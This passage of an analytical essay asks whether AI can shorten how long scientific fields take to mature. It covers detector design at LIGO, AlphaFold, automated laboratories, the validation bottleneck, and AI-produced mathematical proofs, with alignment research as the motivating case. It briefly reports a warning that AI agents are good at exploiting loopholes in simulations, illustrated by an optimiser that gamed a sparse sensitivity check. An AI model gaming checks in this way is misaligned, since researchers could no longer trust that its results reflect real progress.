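The long-run record also gives the optimists some support. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but argues that people have also become better at finding them, and that growth has sped up over the long run. That would make the slower growth of the past 50 years the exception. If so, new tools and more researchers have changed the pace of progress before, and a base rate from one period may not hold in the next.

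The reply is strong for fields that were delayed by the limits of people's thinking, but weaker for fields delayed by something else. An AI system that understood PCSK9 perfectly would still have needed patients to take the drug. Blekhman argues that most of the real delays in biomedicine also come from things other than thinking, such as the 12 to 18 months it takes to get a grant. By Amdahl's law, even a large speedup in the rest of the work would save little time overall. Blekhman expects large gains eventually, but only once institutions change. Business computing followed that course, with productivity gains arriving more than a decade late, after firms had reorganised their work. A disappointing first few years would therefore be weak evidence that AI will never speed up science.

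The time from a new question to an answer that other researchers rely on is a better test of the two views than the number of papers, which both views predict will rise. This test is especially useful in mathematics and computer science, where few experiments have to wait for cells or patients. If AI handles most of the reasoning in those fields and that time barely falls, AI is having much the same effect as earlier tools. If the time hardly changes while AI helps with each task separately, but falls sharply once AI handles a whole chain of tasks, then what had been missing was the reasoning that connects them.

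Changes in which papers a field cites most would also help show whether AI is speeding up its development. Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts that the most-cited papers will stay at the top for longer as AI increases the number of papers, whereas AI that can find and test neglected ideas should make them change more often. Research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it could mislead, because it counts spending on AI as research effort. A company that spent ten times as much and progressed three times as fast would appear less productive, even though its field was maturing sooner.

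## Can AI shorten the building of instruments and the running of experiments?

Many delays in past sciences had little to do with thinking, because researchers were waiting for engineers to build an instrument or for cells to grow in a dish. AI can still shorten such delays, for example by designing a better instrument or by predicting a result so accurately that nobody needs to measure it. The time saved depends on which part of the delay AI removes.

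### Designing a detector and building one

Scientists and engineers have to design a new instrument, build it, and then calibrate and tune it until its measurements are reliable. AI affects these stages unevenly, as gravitational-wave detectors show.

Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time caused by violent events such as the merger of two black holes. At each of its two sites, the American observatory LIGO detects them by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms and comparing the beams that return. *Generative Optical Design*, from Caltech Experimental Gravity, dates the concept to 1972, when the physicist Rainer Weiss proposed it. LIGO made its first detection in 2015, 43 years later.

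Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, automated the design stage with a search program called Urania. They described a detector as a grid of cells, each holding a beam splitter surrounded by mirrors. Urania can adjust every part, including how much light each mirror lets through. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through is effectively absent, so the program can turn one layout into another by changing numbers gradually, which is much easier than comparing millions of separate layouts. It runs a thousand searches at once, uses a physics simulator to calculate how sensitive each design is, and keeps the improvements. It also removes parts that make no difference and penalises designs that would need more laser power than the mirrors can withstand.

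Urania found 50 detector designs that beat Voyager, a proposed successor to the current LIGO detectors, in simulation. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. Krenn and colleagues made the comparison fair by first tuning Voyager's settings for each type of signal. Caltech Experimental Gravity, a laboratory that took part in the work, estimates that physicists had explored about ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years, while Urania explored thousands in weeks.

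The most impressive design was for studying what happens just after two neutron stars merge. It was about four times as sensitive as Voyager on average. A detector that is twice as sensitive can detect events twice as far away, and so covers eight times the volume of space. Krenn and colleagues used this relationship to calculate that their design could observe up to 69 times as many events as Voyager. But the design was too complicated to build, and a simplified version was only half as sensitive, which would reduce the gain to about ninefold.

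Design has since become even faster. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the slow physics simulator, and used the simulator only to check the results. On their largest test case, a detector with 169 adjustable settings, they reached a target sensitivity in about three and a half hours instead of 32.

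These gains do little to bring a finished detector closer. Krenn and colleagues write that researchers still need to investigate whether anyone could control such a detector and how well it would tolerate noise and lost light. Some of its parts would have to match the design to within 0.1 percent, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity, and the simulations leave out several sources of noise, such as ground vibration. Someone would then have to fund and build the detector.

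In 2002, physicists described how specially prepared light, known as squeezed light, could take a gravitational-wave detector past a limit that quantum physics sets for simpler designs. LIGO achieved this across a broad range of frequencies in 2023. Even if an AI system had produced the idea in an afternoon, LIGO would still have needed most of those 21 years.

The next large detectors will also be slow to arrive. Ono, Holland and colleagues (2026) write in *Fast Control for LIGO Interferometer Lock Acquisition* that the Einstein Telescope and Cosmic Explorer should begin operating "in the coming decades". Geography, money and politics all restrict where such detectors can be built, according to *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026), and a better optical layout does not determine which region gets one.

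But a clever design can make some construction unnecessary. Most of Urania's designs would not need extreme changes to LIGO's sites or new kilometre-long vacuum tubes. Caltech Experimental Gravity believes the design for neutron stars could pick up signals that would otherwise require a detector with much longer arms. If tests confirm this, AI will have replaced a major building project with an upgrade, saving far more time than it did on the design itself.

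### Tuning the instrument

AI has already improved the tuning of a working detector. LIGO's mirrors hang from pendulums, and a control system constantly adjusts them to keep them aligned. These adjustments add noise that hides faint signals at low frequencies. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a neural network to control the mirrors by trial and error in a simulation, then ran it on LIGO's detector in Livingston, Louisiana. The network reduced the control noise more than 30-fold in the target frequency range. Engineers using traditional methods had stopped making progress on this problem, and the network needed no new hardware.

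So far this is a successful trial. The network controlled only one of the detector's many feedback loops, although it was the hardest, and the tests Buchli and colleagues describe lasted hours at most.

Better tuning saves few days directly and helps mainly by making each day of observation more productive. When a disturbance knocks LIGO out of its working state, the control system has to return the mirrors and lasers to that state. Ono and colleagues estimate that failures in one delicate part of this process took about four days of observing from the Livingston site between April 2024 and January 2025, or 1.4 percent of that observing run. They propose to recover the time with ordinary control engineering. A more sensitive detector could save much more time, because it would observe more events per month and physicists would collect enough of them sooner.

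### AlphaFold and the measurements it learned from

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, made many measurements unnecessary. A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a shape by experiment, often by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain. AI has now predicted the shape of practically every known protein, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Summer 2026 Bulletin* (2026).

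The predictions would be much less useful if researchers could not tell the good ones from the bad. AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a structure, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives these scores as one reason scientists value it. A biologist can rely on the parts with high scores and study the rest in the laboratory.

AlphaFold is the best example of AI removing an experimental bottleneck, because it spared biologists a great many measurements of protein structures. But it was trained on structures that biologists had already measured and had been depositing in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. When the version of AlphaFold that transformed the field appeared in 2020, the archive held well over 100,000 structures. AlphaFold's success therefore does not show that AI could do the same for a young field that lacks such data.

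A young field usually has no such archive. Its researchers must first agree on what to measure and then spend years measuring it, and those years make up most of the time that a base rate for maturity covers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI's clearest breakthroughs in science have come in fields with strong data infrastructure, such as structural biology and materials science. Future AI systems may learn from far fewer examples, which would weaken this objection.

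AlphaFold also solves a single problem, which most scientists don't work on. Fengli Xu of Tsinghua University sometimes asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help with their research, and few people raise their hands. When he offers them a junior PhD student instead, 80 to 90 percent say yes, according to Sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*.

### How much faster are experiments now?

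The most systematic estimate for laboratory science comes from Hebenstreit and colleagues, whose example of a three-year biomedical project illustrated Amdahl's law. In a scoping review, a broad survey of published research on a question, they collected 20 estimates of how many times faster AI had made a research task. Most were either below 3 or far above it. From the lower group, they estimated that current AI can make both cognitive and physical work about 2 times faster across a whole project. They used the higher group to set ceilings for future AI of 25 times faster for physical tasks and 100 times faster for cognitive ones.

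The ceilings are much less certain than the figure of 2. They come from favourable cases, in which researchers automated one well-defined task from start to finish, and some of the evidence is thin. One reported speedup is an anecdote about a PhD student who used a robotic platform to repeat years of work in a week.

The eight biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted also judged the ceilings against projects they had led. Seven of the eight thought a ceiling of 25 was too high for carrying out experiments, and all seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought 100 was too high for that. One explained that "the blood sampling of 200 individuals simply take[s] a definite time". Eight people are a very small sample, and they may have been judging future AI by the tools they knew in 2025, but they knew where the time in their own projects had gone.

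Their projects had taken six years on average, and cognitive work had filled 73 percent of that time, so automating the laboratory alone would achieve little. In the three-year example, making the compressible laboratory work 25 times as fast shortens the project only from 36 months to 27.4. Making the thinking and writing 100 times as fast shortens it to 12.2 months, 12 of which are laboratory work, so any further gain has to come from the laboratory. With today's estimated speedup of 2 for both kinds of work, the project takes 19.5 months.

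### Why a faster task is not a faster project

In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software chooses what to try next. Reports about such laboratories contain some of the largest speedups in the literature. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that completed 688 experiments in eight days. At an estimated half a day per experiment, a chemist working by hand would need 344 days, so the system was about 43 times as fast.

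The individual experiments were probably not much faster. The system handled 16 samples at once, and if it ran at full capacity day and night, each experiment took about four and a half hours, or roughly half a working day. Nearly all the gain came from running many experiments in parallel and around the clock. Sixteen chemists working in shifts could have achieved much of it, at greater expense.

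How much of that gain carries over to a whole project depends on whether each experiment needs the results of earlier ones. A chemist who wants to test 688 recipes can test them in any order and gets the full 43-fold speedup. If each experiment had to build on the one before, the system could run only one at a time. At four and a half hours each, the 688 experiments would take about 128 days, and the speedup would fall to less than 3-fold. Most research lies between these extremes, with batches of experiments that can run together and pauses while somebody decides what to do next.

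Other delays occur outside the experiments. One company that rents out automated laboratories claims to produce publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months, which is 90 times as fast. But it reports that its customers publish their results only twice as fast, after one year instead of two.

Delays also slowed a project to engineer proteins. Its developers calculated that their system could finish in one to two weeks if it ran continuously. The project actually took six months, partly because of shipping delays, compared with 6 to 12 months by ordinary methods. Better planning might have cut the six months to two. Laboratories may remove many such delays once they reorganise around the machines. Until then, forecasters will greatly overestimate a field's progress if they multiply it by the speedup of its best robot.

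### The validation bottleneck

If AI speeds up generating ideas more than it speeds up testing them, untested ideas will pile up. Google DeepMind calls this the validation bottleneck. Its researchers describe AI agents as "conjecture machines" that can propose many explanations or candidate materials, while finding out which ones are right remains slow and expensive. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time at the facilities they need. Mathematics and computer science are partial exceptions, because a computer can check many of the results.

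The time a test takes varies enormously between fields. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a proof checker can accept a mathematical argument or report an error within seconds. In the search for new materials, calculating whether a compound would be stable takes hours and gives only an indirect answer. Trying to make the compound can take months, and the result still needs interpreting. AI can now suggest millions of new crystal structures, so no laboratory could try to make more than a tiny fraction of them.

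Early survey results are consistent with this. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (*AI in Science: Early Insights*, 2026). The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they spent most of that time on more research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026).

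Saving seven hours is useful, but a scientist who now does 45 hours' work in 38 is working only about 1.2 times as fast. That is well below the twofold speedup that Hebenstreit and colleagues thought current AI could deliver. The scientists also estimated the saving themselves, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

The growing backlog of untested hypotheses could mean that testing is slowing science down, or that AI has made it easy to write down weak hypotheses that nobody would have bothered with before. In the second case the backlog does little harm, because most of the hypotheses in it aren't worth testing.

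Other evidence suggests that AI helps least with tests that need a laboratory. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the same survey found less benefit for such tests. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes more than half a million work-related messages from academic scientists to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do very well.

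Governments and companies can increase the capacity for experiments by paying for more laboratories. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated laboratories. But automated laboratories suit only some fields and are still at an early stage. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind expect the cost of physical tests to stay high unless somebody invests heavily in infrastructure. Google DeepMind sells AI to scientists, so it has an interest in the view that the remaining problem is a shortage of laboratories. Even with more money, particle accelerators and similar facilities would still take years to build.

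### Choosing better experiments

AI can help a field choose better ideas to test, even when the validation bottleneck limits how many it can test. Imagine a laboratory that can run 20 tests a year, of which one succeeds. If AI triples the number of ideas, the laboratory still runs 20 tests and makes one discovery. If AI instead ranks the ideas so well that one test in five succeeds, the laboratory makes four discoveries a year, even though each experiment takes as long as before.

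There is some evidence that AI can shorten experimental work. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed attempts to make new crystals was better than experienced chemists at predicting which conditions would work. A small early test in which Google's Co-Scientist picked out promising drugs for liver disease provides similar evidence.

The 2016 study also shows that good ranking is difficult because scientists rarely publish their failures. A model given every paper in a field would still lack data on most of what went wrong. Laboratories that keep and share records of failed experiments could gain a great deal from AI, but a new field has had little time to accumulate such records.

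### What nobody can hurry

Better choices reduce the number of experiments, but some of the remaining ones will take as long as they always have, because cells need time to divide and tumours in mice need time to grow. A treatment meant to slow human ageing is an extreme case, because directly proving that it lengthens life would mean following people for decades.

In medicine, AI can speed up early drug research much more than it speeds up drug development as a whole. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that used AI to find a drug candidate for a lung disease and have it ready for the final tests before human trials in 18 months. This usually takes five or six years, so the work went more than three times as fast. But if a drug needs 12 years in all and human trials take as long as before, saving four years makes the whole process only 1.5 times as fast.

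AI could even make trials harder to run. Trials depend on volunteers, and recruitment problems already delay many of them or end them early. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if AI produces treatments for ever more specific groups of patients, fewer people will be eligible for each trial.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring something that changes sooner. American regulators approved two PCSK9 drugs in 2015 because the drugs lowered cholesterol, before long trials had shown that they prevented heart attacks. But doctors trusted cholesterol as a substitute measure because decades of earlier trials had linked it to heart disease.

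### How far can simulation replace experiments?

Simulation would be the most powerful way to avoid slow experiments, and AI makes simulations quicker to write and run. Simulation works well where scientists already know the relevant laws. The neural network that steadied LIGO's mirrors learned entirely in simulation and worked on the real detector without further training. Buchli and colleagues had built the simulation from measurements of the observatory, and they varied its conditions during training so that the network would not depend on the simulation's exact details.

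The search for new detectors shows how a simulation can mislead even in well-understood physics. The program Urania scored each design by its sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When Krenn and colleagues used fewer, it produced useless designs that were extremely sensitive only at the frequencies it checked. The search also left out noise from the heat of the mirrors, which was far too high in their simplified designs, so they had to optimise those designs again. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are particularly good at finding such loopholes. They recommend using simulations to filter out bad ideas before a real test, not to replace the test.

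Biology is a much harder case, because nobody can write down the laws of a living cell as physicists can for a beam of light. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that even advanced models struggle to predict what a cell will do unless researchers have already disturbed cells in many ways and recorded what happened. Old medical records can't easily replace experiments either, because they can show that patients who took a drug did better, but not, without further assumptions, that the drug was the reason.

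Simulation is therefore likely to help a field most after its researchers have done many of the slow experiments, which researchers in a young field have not. It could still help a young field mature sooner by reducing the number of slow experiments that researchers must do one after another. Waiting is a much smaller problem when experiments take hours or weeks, as they often do for alignment researchers, who can run many of theirs on AI models.

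## Can AI supply conceptual insight?

If slow experiments are a minor problem for alignment researchers, a lack of ideas may hold them up more. "Insight" can mean several kinds of achievement, and AI is much better at some than others.

Researchers can advance a science in three ways. They can solve a problem that somebody has already stated precisely, as Andrew Wiles did when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem. They can find a hypothesis worth testing, such as that a certain virus causes a disease. They can also invent the concepts needed to state a field's problems. Until Claude Shannon defined information as a measurable quantity in 1948, engineers could not properly ask how much of it a telephone line could carry.

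Young fields mostly lack concepts, as the study of electricity did before Franklin and interpretability arguably still does. The evidence that AI can help is strongest for solving problems people have already stated and weakest for forming new concepts.

### The unit distance problem

Mathematics best shows what AI can do with stated problems, because mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than n. In May 2026 an internal model at OpenAI disproved the conjecture. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, gives a simplified proof with their comments.

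Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. Two grid points a steps apart horizontally and b steps apart vertically are √(a² + b²) apart, and some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid turns that distance into 1. Larger grids allow numbers with more such sums, but the number of sums grows slowly. A grid of n points gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit pairs, where c is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős believed that no arrangement could keep the exponent more than a fixed positive amount above 1.

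The model found arrangements that do. The grid point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Such numbers belong to a number field, a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The degree of a field is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is 2 here. The obvious way to generalise the grid is to choose one field of higher degree and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this looks hopeless because it gives the same result as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests the choice of field matters.

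The model kept the size of the region fixed and let the degree grow. In a suitable field of degree 2f, every number has f coordinates, each of which is a point on a flat sheet. The region contains at most A^f numbers, and at least B^f pairs of them are exactly one unit apart in every coordinate, with B larger than A. Keeping just one coordinate of each number puts all the points on one sheet, with those pairs still one unit apart. If there are n = A^f points, the number of unit pairs is at least

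B^f = n^(log B / log A).

The exponent doesn't depend on f, so it exceeds 1 by the same amount however large n becomes. That amount is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the simplified proof, but any fixed amount refutes the conjecture.

Letting the degree grow was the new step. Most of the rest was already in the literature. Number theorists had known since 1964 how to build infinite towers of suitable fields, and had used them to design error-correcting codes. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample himself and considered increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

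### How much insight did it take?

Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try fields of increasing degree. An expert might need a few more, but Gowers guesses the whole set would be short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture by Erdős would need a much longer set. Guth and Katz brought unexpected tools into the subject, which led to solutions of many other problems.

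The mathematician Thomas Bloom says that to find the counterexample, a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know the relevant theory well. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that experts like the nine could have found it about as quickly as they digested the AI's proof, but nobody had a reason to bring them together.

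If they are right, the field lacked somebody with the right knowledge and enough patience for an unpromising approach, not a concept. This still matters for forecasts, because part of the 80-year delay came from people looking in the wrong place, and AI can shorten such delays wherever somebody has stated the problem.

### Two harder cases

By Aragon's count in *One Tiny Map*, the Jacobian conjecture had survived 87 years of partial results and failed proofs. In three dimensions, it concerns maps that use polynomials to turn three numbers into three others. The conjecture was that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart.

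On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map that sends three different points to (−¼, 0, 0). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Trial and error was unlikely to find it, because more than a thousand equations have to hold at once, while each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust (Terence Tao, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, What's new, 2026).

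Tao's post appeared the day after the announcement and contained a geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them could be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But those pairs are far apart, and a small change to a pair always changes the product as long as its linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common. The rest of the argument shows that a certain collection of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could check that step by calculation, but had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

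The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November 2026, are harder to attribute to a neglected approach. They settle a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains it using two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine many products of entries, but the determinant subtracts some of them while the permanent adds them all. The determinant can be computed quickly. Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

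Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least about n^(c·(log n)^(1/3)) operations, where c is a positive constant. Because the exponent grows with n, this bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the number needed may be much higher. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs seem to use a highly original "compression" step and then diagonalisation, a very old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme mathematicians had developed to answer a closely related question.

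张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese news article, that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the proofs that VP≠VNP went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Gowers had predicted in May that AI would soon solve problems that people could not easily dismiss as simpler than they had looked, and this seems to be one. AI can therefore invent new methods, but the concepts were Valiant's, because he had defined VP and VNP, the two classes of problems that the proofs separate.

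### How long do conjectures stay open?

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, once estimated how long famous conjectures take to resolve. The times roughly fitted an exponential distribution with a half-life of about 100 years. Under such a distribution, an open conjecture has the same chance of falling in any year, however old it is:

1 − 2^(−1/100) ≈ 0.7 percent.

AI Impacts warned that several biases probably distort the estimate. One likely bias is that people forget conjectures that somebody settles quickly.

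The year 2026 does not fit this rate. Besides the three results above, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* answers a central question in group theory and disproves a longstanding conjecture by Alain Connes. At 0.7 percent a year, mathematicians would need nearly 900 equally famous open problems to expect six solutions in one year.

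Counting successes after the fact exaggerates the change, so it is better to use a list made in advance. On April 16, 2026, Thomas Bloom published his ten top Erdős problems, partly to show that they were not all easy. OpenAI's model solved one of them, the unit distance problem, about a month later. At the old rate, the chance that any of the ten would be solved within a month was about 0.6 percent.

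The old rate is out of date for famous problems, but it is too early to estimate a new one. AI companies choose which problems to attack and can spend heavily on them. The Next Web reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars, on a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Failures also get less publicity than successes. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, argued in August that AI was not yet better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because if it were, its speed would have let it produce many more results.

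Individual mathematicians may have gained much less from AI than headlines suggest. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports being about 50 percent more productive, even though AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. By Amdahl's law, making a third of the work instant and leaving the rest unchanged would produce this gain. Dynomight's work also includes thinking of ideas for theorems and reorganising results to make them clearer, and dynomight finds AI still bad at parts of the job. The figure is one person's impression, and dynomight expects larger gains once people stop fitting AI into their old habits.

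### Finding a useful hypothesis

The best-known case of an AI system finding a scientific hypothesis involves José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Google's Co-Scientist. Google DeepMind reports that the system returned five ranked explanations within two days, and that the first was his team's own hypothesis, that some superbugs pick up tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species.

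People disagree about how much of this Co-Scientist worked out for itself. New Scientist reported in 2025 that Penadés's team had published a paper in 2023 on how mobile pieces of DNA in these bacteria take tails from viruses, and that Co-Scientist had access to it. At the time, the team thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist therefore had to drop that restriction, which is a smaller step than coming up with the idea that the DNA takes tails from viruses at all. Penadés told the magazine that the pieces of the answer had already been published in different places and that the system had put them together.

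Combining published pieces is still useful, and Penadés's own team took years to do it. But Google DeepMind's remark that the idea would have saved the team years needs some care, because part of the decade went on experiments to prove the hypothesis, which Co-Scientist did not run. Penadés had also already found a good question, how to explain the superbugs' host range, and knew which facts were relevant to it. Co-Scientist did not have to find the question itself.

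Google DeepMind acknowledges that scientists want hypotheses that are new as well as consistent with the literature, but that an AI system tuned to avoid mistakes tends to suggest what people already believe. Such suggestions are often good in a mature field, but the literature in a young field may rest on the wrong concepts, and a system that stays close to it will repeat them.

### The 1911 test

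Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that requires something closer to inventing concepts. The test is whether an AI system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Newton had treated gravity as a force between objects, whereas Einstein's theory explains it as the curvature of space and time, an idea physicists did not have in 1911.

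Even so, many of the ingredients existed. Einstein had published special relativity and realised that a person in free fall feels no weight. Mathematicians had a theory of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit did not quite match Newton's predictions.

The instructions therefore affect what the test measures. An experimenter who asks for a theory of gravity that is consistent with special relativity and explains Mercury's orbit has already done some of Einstein's work by stating the problem. If the experimenter only asks what is wrong with physics, the system has to identify gravity as the weak point and then come up with curved spacetime. The vaguer request is the better test for a young field, where nobody can write the more specific one.

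The test is also hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's leading models are trained on, so a system might fail because it had too little training data. Later editions and footnotes could also reveal the answer. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained language models on text from before 1913, but the models are small and intended for historical research. If a much stronger system passed, that would be good evidence that AI can invent concepts. However, general relativity may be an unusually favourable case, because the mathematics it needed already existed and the final theory could be checked against Mercury's orbit.

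### Do solutions still bring understanding?

Some mathematicians doubt that AI's successes are a sign of conceptual progress. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or connected them to earlier work. The medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground".

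Gowers agreed with much of this but did not sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he objects that while some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, others want understanding because it helps them solve problems, and he does not think the second group is wrong. He accepts that people learn from trying to solve problems. As a boy he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and he later understood that topic much better than he would have otherwise.

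Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already build on theorems they do not fully understand, including one whose proof is thousands of pages long. What counts as understanding has changed before and may change again. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and then stop there.

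Another reply is that solutions often bring new concepts, whether a human or an AI finds them. The results of 2026 partly support this. Mathematicians had a geometric explanation of the Jacobian counterexample within about a day. Gur thinks the proofs of VP ≠ VNP provide powerful tools, although nobody yet knows how widely they apply. The unit distance proof is a weaker example. Thomas Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to whether it taught mathematicians something new, because it showed how much number theory can contribute to such problems but introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

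The medallists are probably right that a solved problem is now weaker evidence of understanding. A forecaster who counted solved conjectures would overestimate how fast mathematics was maturing, because people still have to extract and learn the ideas. But the critics are right that solving problems is still connected to understanding. An unexplained answer also helps people know where to look, and explaining a true result is usually easier than searching for it.

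### Fields whose problems are not yet well stated

Less of this success carries over to a field without well-stated problems. Daniel Litt, another of the nine who wrote about the unit distance proof, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from "trawling through entire problem lists". A young field has few such lists, and they may contain the wrong problems. Litt adds that many researchers in his own area develop long programmes of theory instead of working on single problems. AI had made little difference there by May 2026, although he did not expect that to last.

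Cohn (2026) argues more generally in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Alignment researchers often face this difficulty. For example, a company could not usefully tell 10,000 agents to prove that a model never deceives anyone until somebody had decided what deception means inside a neural network and what would count as proof of its absence. If the definition were bad, the agents might complete the proof and leave the model as dangerous as before.

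AI also has less to draw on in a young field like alignment, which has no stock of settled results comparable to that of mathematics. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, thinks a key reason for AI's success is that the models have absorbed the entire past literature of mathematics. Her example of a prompt that can now solve a hard problem includes a suggestion of earlier work to build on. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, notes that Tristan Buckmaster gave two earlier mathematicians considerable credit for the ideas behind a result on fluid flow that he and Alpöge had found.

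However, the missing concept may already exist in another field. The unit distance proof applied number theory to a geometry problem, and Co-Scientist combined findings from separate papers. Much of interpretability already comes from neuroscience, so alignment researchers might gain a lot from a system that draws on many fields and can try a hundred unpromising analogies.

AI could also help people discard bad concepts sooner. Researchers often find the flaw in a definition by working through its consequences until they reach an absurd one. A system that can find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture might do this for a proposed definition of deception in an afternoon. The field would then test many more definitions in a year, even if people had to propose every one.

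Humans may not have to supply the key ideas. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quoted by Tao (2026), Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects human expertise to remain essential for finding promising questions and providing key ideas. The claim about key ideas already looks doubtful. Aaronson describes a new algorithm for a network problem that had been open for decades, whose human co-authors write that AI generated the main ideas with minimal intellectual help from them. The co-authors did choose the question, but Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions too, as well as building theories and formulating definitions.

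A forecast can depend heavily on whether AI speeds up the search for concepts. In the invented field that took 35 years to mature, the wait for insight lasted 8.75 years. Suppose that half of that time went to solving stated problems, which AI makes 100 times as fast, and half to finding the right concepts, which AI does not speed up. The wait then falls to about 4.4 years. If AI also made finding concepts three times as fast, the wait would fall to 1.5 years. More solved conjectures would be weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. A definition that an AI system proposed and a young field adopted would be much better evidence.

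## Can AI help a field reach agreement sooner?

A young field adopts a definition or a result once enough of its researchers are willing to build on it. Until then, each group has to start from its own foundations, as experimenters on electricity did before Franklin. After that, researchers can treat the result as settled and work on the next step instead of repeating the experiment or rechecking the proof.

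Agreement about a result can mean that people have checked that it is true, understood why it is true, or decided that it matters enough to build on. A mathematician may trust a computer-checked proof without being able to follow it, and a field may accept a correct result and then ignore it for decades. In mathematics, AI has made checking much faster. It has helped far less with understanding results or judging their importance, and it may be slowing both by giving researchers so much more to read.

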